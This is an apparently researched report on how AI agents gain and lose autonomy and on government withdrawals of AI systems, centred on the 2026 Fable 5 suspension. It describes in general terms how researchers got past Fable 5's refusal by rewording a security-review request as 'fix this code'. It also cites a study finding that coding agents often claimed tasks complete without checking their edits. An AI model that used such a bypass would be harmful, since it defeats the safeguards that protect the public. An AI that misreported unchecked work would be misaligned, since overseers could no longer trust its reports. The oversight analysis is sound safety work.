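- People corrected a smaller share of its outputs than three evaluation periods earlier.
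- That share is below a fixed limit.
- Enough outputs pass a quality test, if a validated one exists.
- A person authorises the promotion.

The system demotes a skill automatically when the correction rate exceeds a separate limit or when the inputs become too unfamiliar. To regain its previous level, the skill must meet all the conditions again and receive a new authorisation. If the company sets the demotion limit above the promotion limit, the two limits form a band like those in the ten-day example.

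Taken literally, the requirement to improve bars a skill with a perfect record, because its correction rate is already zero and cannot fall. A skill that has just had a period of frequent corrections meets the requirement easily.

*Autonomous Incident Resolution at Hyperscale* (Malik, 2026) describes agents that repair faults in a large cloud provider's network. Their levels of authority run from advisory, where the agent suggests and a person acts, to self-improving, where the agent also revises its own procedures. Promotion requires sustained results on several measures, including the success rate, unnecessary actions, rollbacks and how often people override the agent. If failures in one category of incident exceed a threshold within a set time, the agent loses authority for that category only. If failures rise across all categories, the whole system can return to the advisory level.

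Demoting an agent in one category at a time limits the disruption from a false alarm, because the agent can keep repairing other types of fault. This is riskier when the failures share a cause, such as a defect in the underlying model, because the agent's record in other categories then makes it look safer than it is. The system-wide fallback addresses this, but only after failures have become widespread.

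Neither paper tests its demotion rule separately. Weber and Taneja's pilot used 40 to 60 prompts in each condition and had another AI model judge the quality of the outputs. It did not promote or demote any skill. Malik reports that in real operation the agents resolved more than 90 per cent of well-understood faults, took unnecessary action in under 5 per cent of cases and caused no harm visible to customers. These are the operator's own figures, and they do not show how often demotion occurred or what would have happened without it.

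### How much a good record proves

Jarmak (2026), in *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents*, also recommends separate levels for each class of action, because hundreds of successful service restarts don't show whether an agent can safely replace passwords and access keys. But dividing the record this way leaves less evidence for each class. By the 3/n bound from the section on staged rollout, it takes about 3,000 clean actions to rule out a failure rate above 1 in 1,000. An agent that replaces access keys ten times a month would need 25 years. Jarmak concludes that a local record can never justify wider autonomy for some actions, and that irreversible or far-reaching ones should always require human approval.

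Thresholds in published designs can look stricter than they are. *SAFEFLOW* (Li, Zou and colleagues, 2025) proposes raising an agent's trust level once a score based on a Beta distribution passes a threshold such as 0.98, and lowering it after a violation. If the score is the mean of the distribution, starts from Beta(1, 1) and counts every operation equally, 49 clean operations are enough to pass that threshold. At 95 per cent confidence, that record is compatible with a failure rate of almost 6 per cent. One violation raises the requirement to 98 clean operations, so the evidence alone slows the return to the higher trust level, as in the Beta example in the previous section.

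Approval rates also depend on the reviewer, which makes them a weak measure of the agent. Jarmak cites a practitioner's proposal to promote an agent once people approve about 95 per cent of its actions unchanged, but finds no measurements to support that threshold. Reviewers with a long queue may approve familiar actions without much thought. The rate is even less informative if it counts corrected actions as approved. An agent could then score 100 per cent even if a reviewer had to fix the target of every database query, and it would still be unfit to work alone. Jarmak therefore recommends recording corrections and later reversals alongside approvals.

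Weber and Taneja acknowledge that their own formula has the same problem, because a low correction rate can mean either that the agent is competent or that the reviewer has stopped checking. They recommend occasionally planting errors to test reviewers. *Making Agents More Consistent* (Weber and Taneja, 2026) also proposes monitoring how long reviewers take, how often they open the evidence and how often they reject anything. If approvals take seconds, the evidence stays closed and a quarter passes without a rejection, the system stops running unsupervised tests of new automated versions of that skill.

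An agent's own reports are also weak grounds for promotion. *Soei* (Khan and K S, 2026) studied 45 real sessions with coding agents and estimates that 23 per cent of the episodes in which an agent edited code ended without an independent check after the last edit. Of the tasks that agents marked as complete after editing, 58 per cent had no check between the edit and the claim. The unchecked work may have been correct, but a success rate based on such claims would not show whether it was.

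Automatic checks can also miss a whole class of errors. Weber and Taneja built scripts to answer repeated database questions in place of a reasoning model and tested them on 80 questions designed to be hard to classify. The scripts accepted 50 and answered 13 of those wrongly. The main test for admitting a script could not have detected 11 of the 13 errors at any threshold, because it compares the tools a script uses but not the values passed to them. Catching such errors would require a different test for promotion.

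### When a sound agent gets stuck

Raising the requirements for promotion can also keep a sound agent at a low level of authority. Suppose such an agent triggers a false alarm in 5 per cent of weeks. Each alarm moves it down one level, and each promotion requires 20 consecutive weeks without an alarm. The chance of completing those 20 weeks before the next alarm is 0.95²⁰, or about 36 per cent. The agent therefore moves down more often than up and spends most of its time near the lowest level.

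If promotion takes only 10 clean weeks, the chance rises to 60 per cent and the agent tends to climb. A worse agent, with alarms in 10 per cent of weeks, would have a 35 per cent chance and would still tend to sink. In this example, the longer wait holds back the good agent and isn't needed to stop the bad one. A designer should therefore estimate the false-alarm rate before choosing how long an agent must wait. Weber and Taneja warn of a related problem in their own system, where testing that each new version is no worse than the old one can block learning completely.

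A company can keep gathering evidence about an agent after demoting it, but not after shutting it down. An agent at the advisory level still makes suggestions, and people can compare them with what they would have done. However, good suggestions do not show how the agent behaves when nobody is checking, so the company may have to allow some unattended work on low-risk tasks before it can fairly judge whether to promote the agent.

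### How agents trust one another

Agents that work in teams also have to decide how closely to check their teammates. *Trust Between AI Agents* (Chen, 2026) measured this with a four-agent survival game run in June 2026. Each agent knows one part of a four-part password. It can pay a coin to check another part, or volunteer a complete password. A correct password frees the survivors, while a wrong one kills the volunteer. If nobody volunteers in a round, the game eliminates an agent at random. The same model plays three of the agents and a script controls the fourth, so Chen could decide when the fourth was wrong.

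Chen compared each model with a version of itself that had no memory of earlier games. When the scripted partner was always right, the four more capable models made roughly 60 to 85 per cent fewer checks than their versions without memory. GPT-5.1 made 0.4 checks per game with memory and 2.8 without. Two smaller models changed much less, and the drop for Gemini 2.5 Flash could have been due to chance. These figures count checks on every teammate. Without memory, GPT-5.1 made only 7 per cent of its checks on the scripted partner, so most of its reduction was in checks on the other two teammates.

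Models increased their checking again after a partner failed. When the partner was reliable for three games and then failed twice, Claude Opus 4.6 averaged 2.5 checks per game, against 1.3 with a partner that never failed. Chen finds that trust recovered more slowly than it formed. Models checked a reliable partner less within a few games, but after a failure most did not return to that level before the 11 games ended. The effect of a failure varied by model. After a single failure in the opening game, Claude Sonnet 4.6 averaged 2.2 checks, the same as with a perfect partner, while Gemini 3.1 Pro checked about as much as if it had no memory of the partner.

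The timing of failures mattered as well as their number. Sonnet later aimed 57 per cent of its checks at the partner when that partner had failed in games 1 and 2, compared with 24 per cent when it had failed in games 1 and 5. For Opus, the shares were 53 and 37 per cent. Both schedules contain two failures and nine successes, so this behaviour is path-dependent in Page's strict sense, although nobody wrote a rule requiring it. It could still be reasonable if two failures in a row suggest a lasting fault and two separate ones suggest bad luck.

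Each model played only 10 runs per failure schedule and 5 with the reliable partner, and the puzzles were simple arithmetic, so the differences between models are tentative. More checking did not make the agents safer in this game. GPT-5.1 earned the most coins in every scenario, and Gemini 2.5 Flash, which checked most, earned the fewest. Almost all of Flash's deaths occurred because nobody had volunteered. But Chen's game penalizes delay by design, and frequent checking could be an advantage in work where a wrong action does far more harm than a late one.

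## Withdrawal and reinstatement ordered by governments

The promotion rules for agents leave one organisation in charge of both withdrawing and restoring authority. When a government orders a withdrawal, the company can repair its system and still need an official's permission to restore it. If the official has not said what would be enough, the company has to negotiate.

An order can also cut off people it does not cover, because the company has to carry it out with the controls it already has. If those controls cannot separate the people covered from everyone else, the company must cut off both groups. This happened in June 2026, when the US Department of Commerce restricted two Anthropic models that had been on the market for three days.

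### The Fable 5 and Mythos 5 suspension

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June. Both run on the same underlying model. Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards and at first was available only to a few partners in Project Glasswing, Anthropic's defensive cybersecurity programme. Fable 5 was for the general public. Its classifiers blocked certain questions about cybersecurity and biology and passed them to another model, Opus 4.8, as Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Releases Mythos-Like Model Without Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reported that day.

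On Thursday 11 June, Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, told senior officials that its researchers had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. Financial Express' *How an Amazon warning likely triggered US crackdown on Anthropic’s AI model*, which summarises reports from several American outlets, describes nearly 24 hours of talks in which officials tried to persuade Anthropic to take the model down voluntarily.

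The two sides give different accounts of these talks. In a post quoted by Fortune (2026), David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, said that the government asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix the flaw or withdraw the model, and that Amodei refused. A person familiar with Anthropic's position said the company suddenly had 90 minutes to remove the model and had not heard of any national security threat beforehand. A senior White House official told Politico that export controls were "a last resort after begging them for hours", according to IAPP, an association of privacy professionals.

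The order arrived on Friday 12 June at 5.21 p.m. Washington time and required Anthropic to get a licence before giving any foreign national access to either model. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) explains that the requirement applied worldwide and included Anthropic's own foreign employees. American citizens could in principle have kept their access, but the order took effect immediately and Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality, so it switched off both models for everyone.

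An imperfect check would not have solved the problem. If a hypothetical service had 6 million users who were foreign nationals and a check identified 99 per cent of them, the other 60,000 would still have access without a licence. Unless a company has verified its users before such an order arrives, it can comply safely only by withdrawing the system completely.

Anthropic sent technical staff to Washington that weekend. *The Once And Future Fable #3*, by thezvi, reports that a few days later traders on prediction markets put the chance of restoration at 12 per cent by 19 June, 30 per cent by 26 June and 55 per cent by 1 July. The traders were predicting a political decision as much as how long a technical repair would take.

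On 26 June, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick allowed Anthropic to restore Mythos 5 to its own foreign employees and to a list of approved organisations, which according to Bove included more than 100 US companies and federal agencies. Fable 5 remained restricted. Lutnick lifted the restrictions on both models on 30 June, and Anthropic restored access on 1 July. Fable 5 had been public for three days before its withdrawal, which lasted almost three weeks.

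### The dispute over the bypass

The government's public reason was that hostile actors could "jailbreak" the models, using unusually worded prompts to bypass their safeguards. Some officials may have feared, more specifically, that a group linked to China had gained access. Semafor's *White House’s export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access* reports this suspicion, though it was unclear which organisation was involved or how the White House knew. Anthropic said that officials never raised the matter in their talks and that it blocks access from inside China.

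Anthropic claims, based on tests of other models, that the bypass exposed no unique capabilities. By its account, Amazon's researchers got Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities and to write code demonstrating how to exploit one of them. Anthropic says that many less capable models found the same vulnerabilities, and that all eight other models it tested, including its own small model Haiku 4.5 and models from competitors, could produce the same demonstration.

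Some outside experts support this interpretation. Katie Moussouris, who runs Luta Security, appears to be the only independent expert who had read Amazon's report at the time. As thezvi quotes her, the researchers used open-source code with known flaws and new code with flaws they had planted. Fable 5 refused to review the code for security issues, but complied when they asked it to "fix this code". The researchers then turned the results into test scripts through several manual steps. Other cybersecurity experts wrote to the administration that leading models from other companies had the same weakness (Axios' *How the world's top AI models were revived* (2026)).

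The comparison with weaker models is good evidence that the outputs in Amazon's report were not uniquely dangerous, but it answers only part of the government's concern. The researchers had used flaws that many models can find, so their report could not show whether the same wording would also draw out abilities that only Fable 5 has. A bypass is more worrying in a more capable model, even if its first known use is harmless.

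Anthropic's broader objection, in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*, is that every company's safeguards have narrow jailbreaks, so recalling a model over one would halt almost all new releases if the government applied the same standard to everyone. Anthropic benefits from this argument, but no company can meet a standard of perfect resistance, and the government had not announced a lower one. thezvi agrees that Amazon's finding was trivial, but thinks Anthropic should have taken Fable 5 down when the White House asked.

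A senior official also believed that Anthropic's handling of the vulnerabilities had damaged officials' trust in the company, according to Lawrence (2026) in *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*. A developer's poor response to one warning is some evidence of how it will handle the next, but it is not evidence that the model itself is more dangerous.

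Anthropic is the only source for several important facts, including the tests on weaker models and its claim that the government initially offered only verbal evidence. The government's own account is just as brief. In July Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the Commerce bureau responsible for export controls, told Congress that the order was based on an evaluation of the risks and not on a phone call from Amazon. S&P Global (2026) reports that he declined to confirm whether Amazon's chief executive had contacted the White House. An official told Axios that the government had run its own tests, but the results have not been published, so outsiders cannot compare them with Anthropic's.

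### An uncertain legal basis

Commerce used an "is informed" letter, which tells a single company in confidence that it now needs a licence. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* finds the letter's legal basis novel and uncertain. Commerce cited a rule about military-intelligence uses by users from certain countries, including Russia and China, but applied the letter to foreign nationals from every country. It did not explain in the letter which military-intelligence uses the models made possible.

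The main legal question is whether letting someone use a model counts as exporting it. US rules treat the release of controlled technology to a foreign national inside the country as an export. But a person using Fable 5 sends a prompt and receives an answer, and never sees the model's weights or source code. The Commerce Department has said that potential access to a technology is not enough to count as a release. It also traditionally treated cloud computing as a service outside these rules.

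The government could reply that a rival with enough of the model's answers can copy some of its abilities by training another model on them, a process called distillation. The essay counters that engineers can also, with much effort, reconstruct a program's source code from the version that runs on a computer, yet the rules do not treat giving that version to a foreigner inside the US as an export. The company Legion Legaltech challenged the order in court on 23 June. Commerce withdrew the controls a week later.

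The choice of legal tool affected the speed and breadth of the withdrawal. Kessler said such letters do not require the formal sign-off from other departments that licence applications do, so Commerce could act quickly. But export controls, which Tech Policy Press calls a "blunt tool", distinguish people by nationality, whereas the danger of a jailbreak depends on what users do with it. If Anthropic had been able to identify Americans, the order would have let an American attacker keep access while denying it to a foreign defender.

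Members of Congress also questioned the order. In a letter of 18 June, published by Rep. Liccardo's office (2026), they called it a significant new use of export-control powers that raised questions for other AI developers. At the July hearing, Representative Gregory Meeks objected that the administration increasingly makes policy through private letters to individual companies instead of through rules that apply to all of them.

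### What Anthropic had to offer

The 12 June letter did not describe the government's security concern in detail, so Anthropic could not tell from it what repair would satisfy the government. Sacks gave the clearest public condition the next day. He said the administration wanted to lift the restriction once Anthropic had patched the jailbreak and that "the ball is in Anthropic's court" (Tom's Hardware), but the return involved much more than a patch.

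The less protected model came back first, which makes sense if the government treated a list of known users as a substitute for safeguards. In the letter of 26 June, Lutnick also cited Anthropic's commitment to work with the government on protocols, standards and releases, without giving details. He reserved the right to change the licence requirements if circumstances changed, and to change the list of approved organisations "at any time" (Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026)). According to Fortune (2026), it was unclear what Anthropic had done to satisfy the government.

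The second letter attached obligations to the return of both models. According to *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (Baran, 2026), Anthropic agreed to look for and report security risks, work with the government on releasing current and future models, and disclose malicious activity involving Fable or Mythos. Commerce may reimpose the controls if Anthropic fails to meet these obligations or if circumstances change.

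The terms before and after the suspension differed as follows:

| | At release on 9 June | On return on 1 July |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon's technique | Got past the safeguards | Blocked in over 99% of cases, according to Anthropic |
| Harmless requests | Anthropic deliberately blocked many, to be safe | More blocked, especially in coding and debugging |
| Government testing | US and UK government testers examined the safeguards before release | Earlier and broader access to future models and their safeguards |
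| Information sharing | Some existing cooperation | Prompt notice of significant jailbreaks, and threat reports before publication |
| Judging a jailbreak | No common scale | Anthropic and its partners drafting one |
| Export licence | Not required | Not required, but Commerce may reimpose the requirement |

The 99 per cent figure is less reassuring if an attacker can keep trying. If each attempt independently has a 1 per cent chance of getting through, the chance that at least one of 100 attempts succeeds is about 63 per cent. But repeated attempts are easier for monitors to notice, and Anthropic says the few answers that get through are not detailed enough to help an attacker. The figure covers only the one technique that Amazon reported.

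The government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a testing unit within the Department of Commerce, examined both the original and the new safeguards, as Jacobs also reports in *Anthropic's Fable 5 shutdown ends with tougher safeguards and federal approval*. Anthropic says the CAISI researchers agreed that both were "extraordinarily strong". If accurate, this weakens the case for having withdrawn the model. But the description is Anthropic's own, and strong safeguards can still have a gap that justifies a repair.

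Some of the new conditions did not result from the incident. An executive order of 2 June, issued before Fable 5 came out, had already called for a voluntary arrangement under which developers could give the government access to a model up to 30 days before release. Anthropic says its commitments combine earlier cooperation with new proposals, but does not specify which are which. The company would probably have accepted some government testing without the suspension. The classifier aimed at Amazon's technique and the explicit threat to reimpose controls are much easier to attribute to the incident.

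A company that does not know what conditions it must meet to have its model reinstated has a reason to offer more than safety requires. Suppose each week of suspension costs it 20 units and an extra concession costs 5. The concession is worthwhile if it raises the chance of returning a week earlier by more than 25 percentage points, even if it makes the model no safer. Anthropic had another motive because it was preparing to sell shares to the public. Bove points out that investors might worry about a government that could switch off the company's models at will.

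Lutnick said the two weeks of work had served "to ensure alignment across the U.S. Government" (Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*). This suggests more officials had to agree to the return than to the original order, as in the Covid-19 vaccine trials. However, one secretary signed all three letters, and the whole process took 18 days. Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) criticises the policy as volatile rather than slow to reverse.

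### A severity scale for jailbreaks

Anthropic and the government had disagreed partly because they had no common measure of how serious a jailbreak is. After the return, Anthropic published a first draft of a Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale, which runs from CJS-0 (informational) through low, medium and high to CJS-4 (critical). Each level is meant to be several times as serious as the one below. A jailbreak receives points on four questions:

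- **Capability gain:** how far does it take an attacker beyond the tools already available?
- **Breadth:** for how many different targets or types of attack does it work?
- **Ease of weaponization:** how much effort and skill does it take to turn the technique into a working attack?
- **Discoverability:** how easily can an attacker find or obtain the technique?

The points add up to a provisional level. Reviewers may raise it, for instance if there is no quick fix or if the jailbreak is more dangerous when combined with another, but they may not lower it. If the capability gain is zero, however, scoring stops and the jailbreak is rated CJS-0, no matter how broad or easy to find it is.

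Under this rule, Amazon's technique would be CJS-0 if Anthropic is right that weaker models could do everything the technique revealed. The result depends on which tasks the assessor compares. If someone later used the technique to find a flaw that no other model could find, the capability gain would no longer be zero, and the other three questions would also affect the result.

The scale also depends on what other models can do at the time. Anthropic illustrates this with Log4Shell, a serious flaw in widely used software that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that led a model to discover Log4Shell just before then would have been severe, because in the example no other tool could find it. A jailbreak that led to the same discovery today would be CJS-0, because every security scanner detects the flaw.

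If a government based its restrictions on such a scale, a model could qualify for return without any repair, simply because competitors had caught up. The first company to release a new capability would also face stricter treatment than the second. The order of releases would then matter, but for a reason related to present risk, because a second source of the same capability adds less danger than the first.

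*Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), by a researcher at the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a think tank, proposes a similar scale with a different emphasis. The scale rates a jailbreak by how many requests it works on, whether it works only in a single exchange or also in long tasks by agents, how dangerous the results are, and how many people can obtain it. Under this proposal, CAISI and the National Security Agency would reproduce each reported attack and test it on other companies' models. Government test results like these would have been more useful in June than either side's unpublished evidence.

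CNAS also recommends matching the response to the severity. From mildest to strictest, the steps are patching the jailbreak, correcting the safeguards more broadly, limiting access to people with a verified identity, and ending public access. In June, the government went almost directly from a request to the strictest step. Neither proposal specifies when a withdrawn model may return, although a government could move back through the same steps as the severity falls.

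### Whether the stricter safeguards were relaxed

Anthropic had promised to make the new cybersecurity classifier more precise, but the first large relaxation, on 7 August, was to its biology classifier. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) says that in the company's tests, the update cut the number of biology requests Fable 5 passed to a weaker model by about 85 per cent. Anthropic had deliberately blocked almost all biology questions at launch, so this change did not undo anything the government had required in June.

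Anthropic relaxed its cybersecurity safeguards on 1 September with a new model, Claude Fable 5.1. According to Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026), some users could expect roughly 60 per cent fewer cybersecurity interruptions per session. Axios also quotes the founder of a company whose customers wanted to rely less on Claude, partly because of the interruptions. Customers were therefore pushing for looser safeguards while the government could still intervene.

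In the system card for Fable 5.1, which describes the model's tests and safeguards, Anthropic says the classifiers make fewer false positives than Fable 5's did "at launch". If this refers to the launch on 9 June, Fable 5.1 interrupts harmless work less often than Fable 5 did even before the suspension. Anthropic also says that it chose a wider safety margin because Fable 5.1 is better at hacking, and that the model's safeguards still trigger more often than those of Opus 5.

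On this evidence, the extra false positives lasted about two months for users who moved to the new model. Anthropic did not simply return to the old classifier. A better classifier can reduce false positives without weakening protection, because it separates harmless from dangerous requests more accurately. All these figures come from Anthropic. As far as is known, the obligations to the government remained in place.

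### ChatGPT in Italy

Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, was the first Western regulator to restrict ChatGPT. On 30 March 2023, it ordered OpenAI to stop processing the personal data of people in Italy. It objected that OpenAI did not properly inform people about its use of their data, had no valid legal basis for collecting so much of it to train its models, and did not check users' ages. OpenAI responded by blocking access from Italy, while people in other countries kept their access.

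Twelve days after the order, the Garante gave OpenAI until 30 April to make several changes. The company had to explain how it used data, rely on consent or legitimate interest instead of a contract with the user as its legal basis for training, let people object to the use of their data, and ask users for their age. It had until the end of September to introduce age verification.

OpenAI restored the service on 28 April, about four weeks after blocking it. It gave Italian users a clearer privacy notice, a form for objecting to the use of their data in training, and a page where they had to confirm their age. OpenAI did not have to change the underlying language model. The Garante let the service return before OpenAI had introduced the required age-verification system, and it continued its investigation. The published conditions made this return easier to predict than Anthropic's.

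### Grok in Indonesia and Malaysia

Indonesia's communications ministry blocked Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, on 10 January 2026, and Malaysia's communications regulator did the same a day later. People had been using Grok to make sexualised images of real people, including children, without their consent. The Malaysian regulator had already sent two notices to the companies behind Grok and found that their replies relied mainly on users reporting abuse. It would not restore access until effective safeguards were in place.

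In mid-January, the social network X, which has Grok built in, announced that Grok would no longer edit photographs of real people to show them in revealing clothes. Malaysia lifted its block on 23 January, after the regulator was satisfied that X had introduced the required safety measures. Indonesia conditionally lifted its block on 1 February, after X set out its measures in a letter, and warned that it could block Grok again if it found further violations.

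Grok returned to Malaysia and Indonesia with fewer image-editing functions, but Indonesians waited nine days longer than Malaysians for largely the same product. The two authorities may have applied different standards, or may only have needed different amounts of time to check the changes. Either way, a system's availability can differ between neighbouring countries even when the incident and the fix are nearly the same.

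### Cruise's robotaxis in California

On 2 October 2023, a human-driven car hit a pedestrian in San Francisco and threw her into the path of a driverless taxi operated by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The taxi hit her, stopped, and then dragged her about 20 feet while trying to pull over. California's Department of Motor Vehicles suspended Cruise's permits for driverless testing and commercial deployment on 24 October. The department considered the vehicles unsafe for public operation and accused Cruise of misrepresenting safety information.

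The department said Cruise had at first shown officials video of the accident only up to the initial stop, without the dragging. Cruise disputed this. The loss of trust made a return harder, because regulators depend heavily on a company's own data to judge whether its vehicles are safe.

The department listed the steps for applying to have the permits reinstated, but set no time limit and said it would not approve an application until it was satisfied. Cruise's separate permit for testing with a human safety driver remained valid. Cruise stopped driverless operations throughout the United States two days after the order, and changed the software so that its cars would be less likely to pull over after a similar collision.

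In September 2024, Cruise brought a few cars back to two Californian cities, initially with human drivers. It had not regained its driverless permits when General Motors stopped funding its robotaxi business that December, citing the time and money needed and growing competition. This decision made the suspension permanent without a final refusal from the regulator, so it is impossible to know whether Cruise could eventually have met the department's standard.

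The AI services returned within about four weeks and Cruise never did, but the difference is hard to attribute to the form of the orders. A chatbot company can add a filter or a privacy notice in days, while a robotaxi company has to show that its vehicles will drive safely in rare situations on public roads. Cruise also had to persuade officials that its reports were complete.

### Powers under the EU AI Act

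The European Union's AI Act contains written procedures for most of the steps that the Department of Commerce improvised. Under the Act, withdrawal prevents a system still in the supply chain from reaching the market. Recall covers systems that organisations already have, and means returning them to the provider, taking them out of service or disabling them.

Under Article 79, a national authority that has sufficient reason to think an AI system presents a risk must evaluate it. If the system breaks the Act's rules, the authority must require the company to correct, withdraw or recall it. The authority sets a deadline of at most 15 working days, or less where other product laws set a shorter limit. If the company does not act adequately, the authority can restrict the system in its country or order its withdrawal or recall.

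Under Article 82 of the EU AI Act, an authority can require changes to a high-risk system that complies fully with the Act but still endangers health, safety, fundamental rights or other public interests. High-risk systems include those used in hiring or medical devices.

These powers have applied since 2 August 2026, but many of the rules they are meant to enforce do not apply yet. An amendment in July postponed the main requirements for high-risk systems to December 2027, or to August 2028 for systems built into certain regulated products. The postponed requirements include providers' duty under Article 20 to correct, withdraw, disable or recall a high-risk system as soon as they have reason to think it breaks the rules. Until then, authorities can mainly enforce the parts of the Act that already apply, such as its bans on certain practices.

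For general-purpose models like Fable 5, the European Commission holds the power. Under Article 93, it can request that a provider comply with its obligations, reduce a serious systemic risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall the model. The Act calls this a request, but the Commission can fine a provider that ignores it up to 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover or 15 million euros, whichever is higher. These enforcement powers also took effect on 2 August 2026.

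Before making a request, the Commission may open a structured dialogue with the provider. If the provider offers commitments that address a systemic risk, the Commission can make them binding and declare that there are no further grounds for action. This resembles the agreement between Anthropic and the US government, except that the law describes the procedure in advance and the two sides can bargain before a withdrawal instead of after one.

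The Act covers reinstatement in much less detail. It sets no general procedure, no fixed standard of evidence for a repaired system, and no deadline for an authority to decide on the system's return. A company that brings its system into compliance has a strong argument that the restriction no longer has a basis, but it may still have to persuade the authority that imposed the restriction.

Two provisions offer some protection against a mistaken restriction. Authorities must normally hear the company before they act. If urgency prevents this, they must hear it as soon as possible afterwards and promptly review the measure. Other member states or the Commission can also object to a national restriction within three months. The Commission then decides whether the restriction was justified, normally within six months of the original notification. If the Commission finds it unjustified, the country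 must lift it. Otherwise, the other member states must also restrict the system, for example by withdrawing it from their markets. The Act has no matching procedure for reopening the other markets when one country restores a repaired system.

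## What users and organisations do not get back when a system is withdrawn

People and organisations change while they use an AI system. Doctors may get out of practice at working without it, a company may reorganise its staff around it, and users may become attached to a particular model. If a developer or a government later withdraws the system, some of these changes remain. They also affect the next decision about withdrawal, because withdrawal does more harm when the people who used to do the work can no longer do it as well.

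### A missing tool or a changed person

People may perform worse after losing an AI system because they no longer have a useful tool, as an accountant is slower without a spreadsheet. Using the system may also have changed what they can do alone. Herrera-Poyatos, Peláez-González and colleagues point out in *What Human-AI Interaction Leaves Behind* (2026) that a drop in performance after removal is not by itself evidence of lost ability.

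A comparison with similar people who never had the system can separate the two causes. Let W be performance with the system, A performance after its removal, and N the performance of the people who never had it. The total drop is then

W − A = (W − N) + (N − A)

In an invented example, people score 80 with a system and 65 after it is withdrawn, but would have scored 70 if they had never used it. Of the 15 points they lose, 10 are the help the system gave and 5 are a decline in their own ability. A company that compares only its staff's scores with and without the system would overestimate that decline threefold.

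### A model of lost capacity

*Automation and the Depreciation of Adaptive Capacity* (Battu, 2026) presents a mathematical model in which temporary use of AI can cause a permanent loss of ability. The work is purely theoretical, and Battu chose the model's parameters to illustrate the argument rather than fitting them to data.

The state variable z, which Battu calls adaptive capacity, runs from 0 to 1. It describes how well a person, firm or research team can cope with unfamiliar problems. People maintain it through exploration, s, which covers diagnosing problems themselves, testing alternatives and revising their work. The intensity of AI use, a, also runs from 0 to 1. With Battu's parameters, the model is

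s = 0.85 − 0.6a

dz/dt = 4s·z²(1 − z) − (1 − s)z

The first equation describes an AI system that supplies finished answers, so people explore less the more they use it. In the second, capacity rebuilds with exploration and decays without it. Because z is squared in the first term, capacity rebuilds disproportionately slowly when it is weak. Battu justifies this by arguing that people need mentors, established routines and some existing competence to relearn a skill.

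Capacity is steady when the two terms cancel out. This always happens at zero, and also when z(1 − z) = (1 − s)/4s, a quadratic equation with up to two solutions. The higher solution is stable, and the lower one is a threshold. Capacity above the threshold moves towards the higher solution, while capacity below it declines towards zero.

| AI use | Exploration | Threshold | High stable state |
|---|---|---|---|
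| 0 | 0.85 | 0.046 | 0.954 |
| 0.25 | 0.70 | 0.122 | 0.878 |
| 0.50 | 0.55 | 0.287 | 0.713 |
| 0.583 | 0.50 | 0.500 | 0.500 |
| 1 | 0.25 | none | none |

As AI use increases, the high state falls and the threshold rises until they meet at a use level of 0.583. Above that level, capacity declines towards zero from any starting point.

Suppose two firms start with a capacity of 0.954, use AI at full intensity for a while and then give it up completely. One unit of time in the model is how long a completely unused capacity takes to fall by 63 per cent. The first firm stops after 4 units, when its capacity is 0.099. This is above the threshold of 0.046 that applies without AI, so the firm recovers, although it needs almost 6 more units to get back to 0.9. The second firm stops after 6 units, when its capacity is 0.024. This is below the threshold, so its capacity keeps falling even without AI.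 Both firms work under identical conditions after they stop, so their recovery depends only on whether they used AI for more or less than about 5.1 units.

To recover, the second firm has to do more than stop using AI. If it raises exploration from 0.85 to 0.95, for example by reserving time for unaided practice, the threshold falls to 0.013 and its capacity starts to grow. Once capacity passes 0.046, the firm can return to its normal routine. Retraining would also work if it raised capacity above the threshold directly.

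The model can also explain why a firm might not notice the loss in time. Capacity matters mainly when the firm has to abandon a routine that no longer works, so familiar work can continue as usual while capacity falls. The rate at which the firm abandons such routines is roughly proportional to exp(−c/z), where z is capacity and c is larger for more difficult changes. If this factor is 1 in 10 at a capacity of 0.8, it is 1 in 100 at 0.4 and 1 in 10,000 at 0.2.

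The permanent loss depends on z being squared. With an exponent of 1, a firm that stopped using AI would recover from any capacity above zero, and history would affect only how long recovery took. The result also reverses for AI that encourages people to explore more, for instance by asking for their own diagnosis before it gives an answer. Battu suggests testing the theory by bringing groups to the same level of AI use through different histories and then giving them unfamiliar problems. The studies below did not run this test, but they measured how people performed without AI after a period of using it.

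### Doctors after AI-assisted colonoscopy

Doctors use colonoscopies to look for adenomas, growths in the bowel that can turn into cancer, and AI software can mark suspicious spots on the screen. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) studied four Polish clinics that introduced such software at the end of 2021. From then on, the date of the examination determined whether the software was on or off. The team compared examinations done without AI in the three months before the software was introduced with those done without it in the three months after. Each of the 19 doctors had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

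Before the clinics introduced AI, the doctors found at least one adenoma in 226 of 795 examinations, or 28.4 per cent. After its introduction, on days when they worked without it, they found at least one in 145 of 648, or 22.4 per cent. The 95 per cent confidence interval for the drop runs from 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points, and the association remained after the team adjusted for patients' age and sex. The number of advanced adenomas per examination hardly changed.

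On days with AI, the rate was 25.3 per cent. If the software caused all these differences, introducing it was a mistake, because the doctors had found more adenomas before they had it. But detection is now worse on any day the software is switched off, so removing it is hard to justify. A clinic that compares only days with and without AI would conclude that the software helps. Budzyń and colleagues suspect that earlier randomised trials may have overestimated the benefit of AI in this way. Zhou (2025) replies in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy* that one would first have to check whether the doctors in each trial's comparison group had also been using AI.

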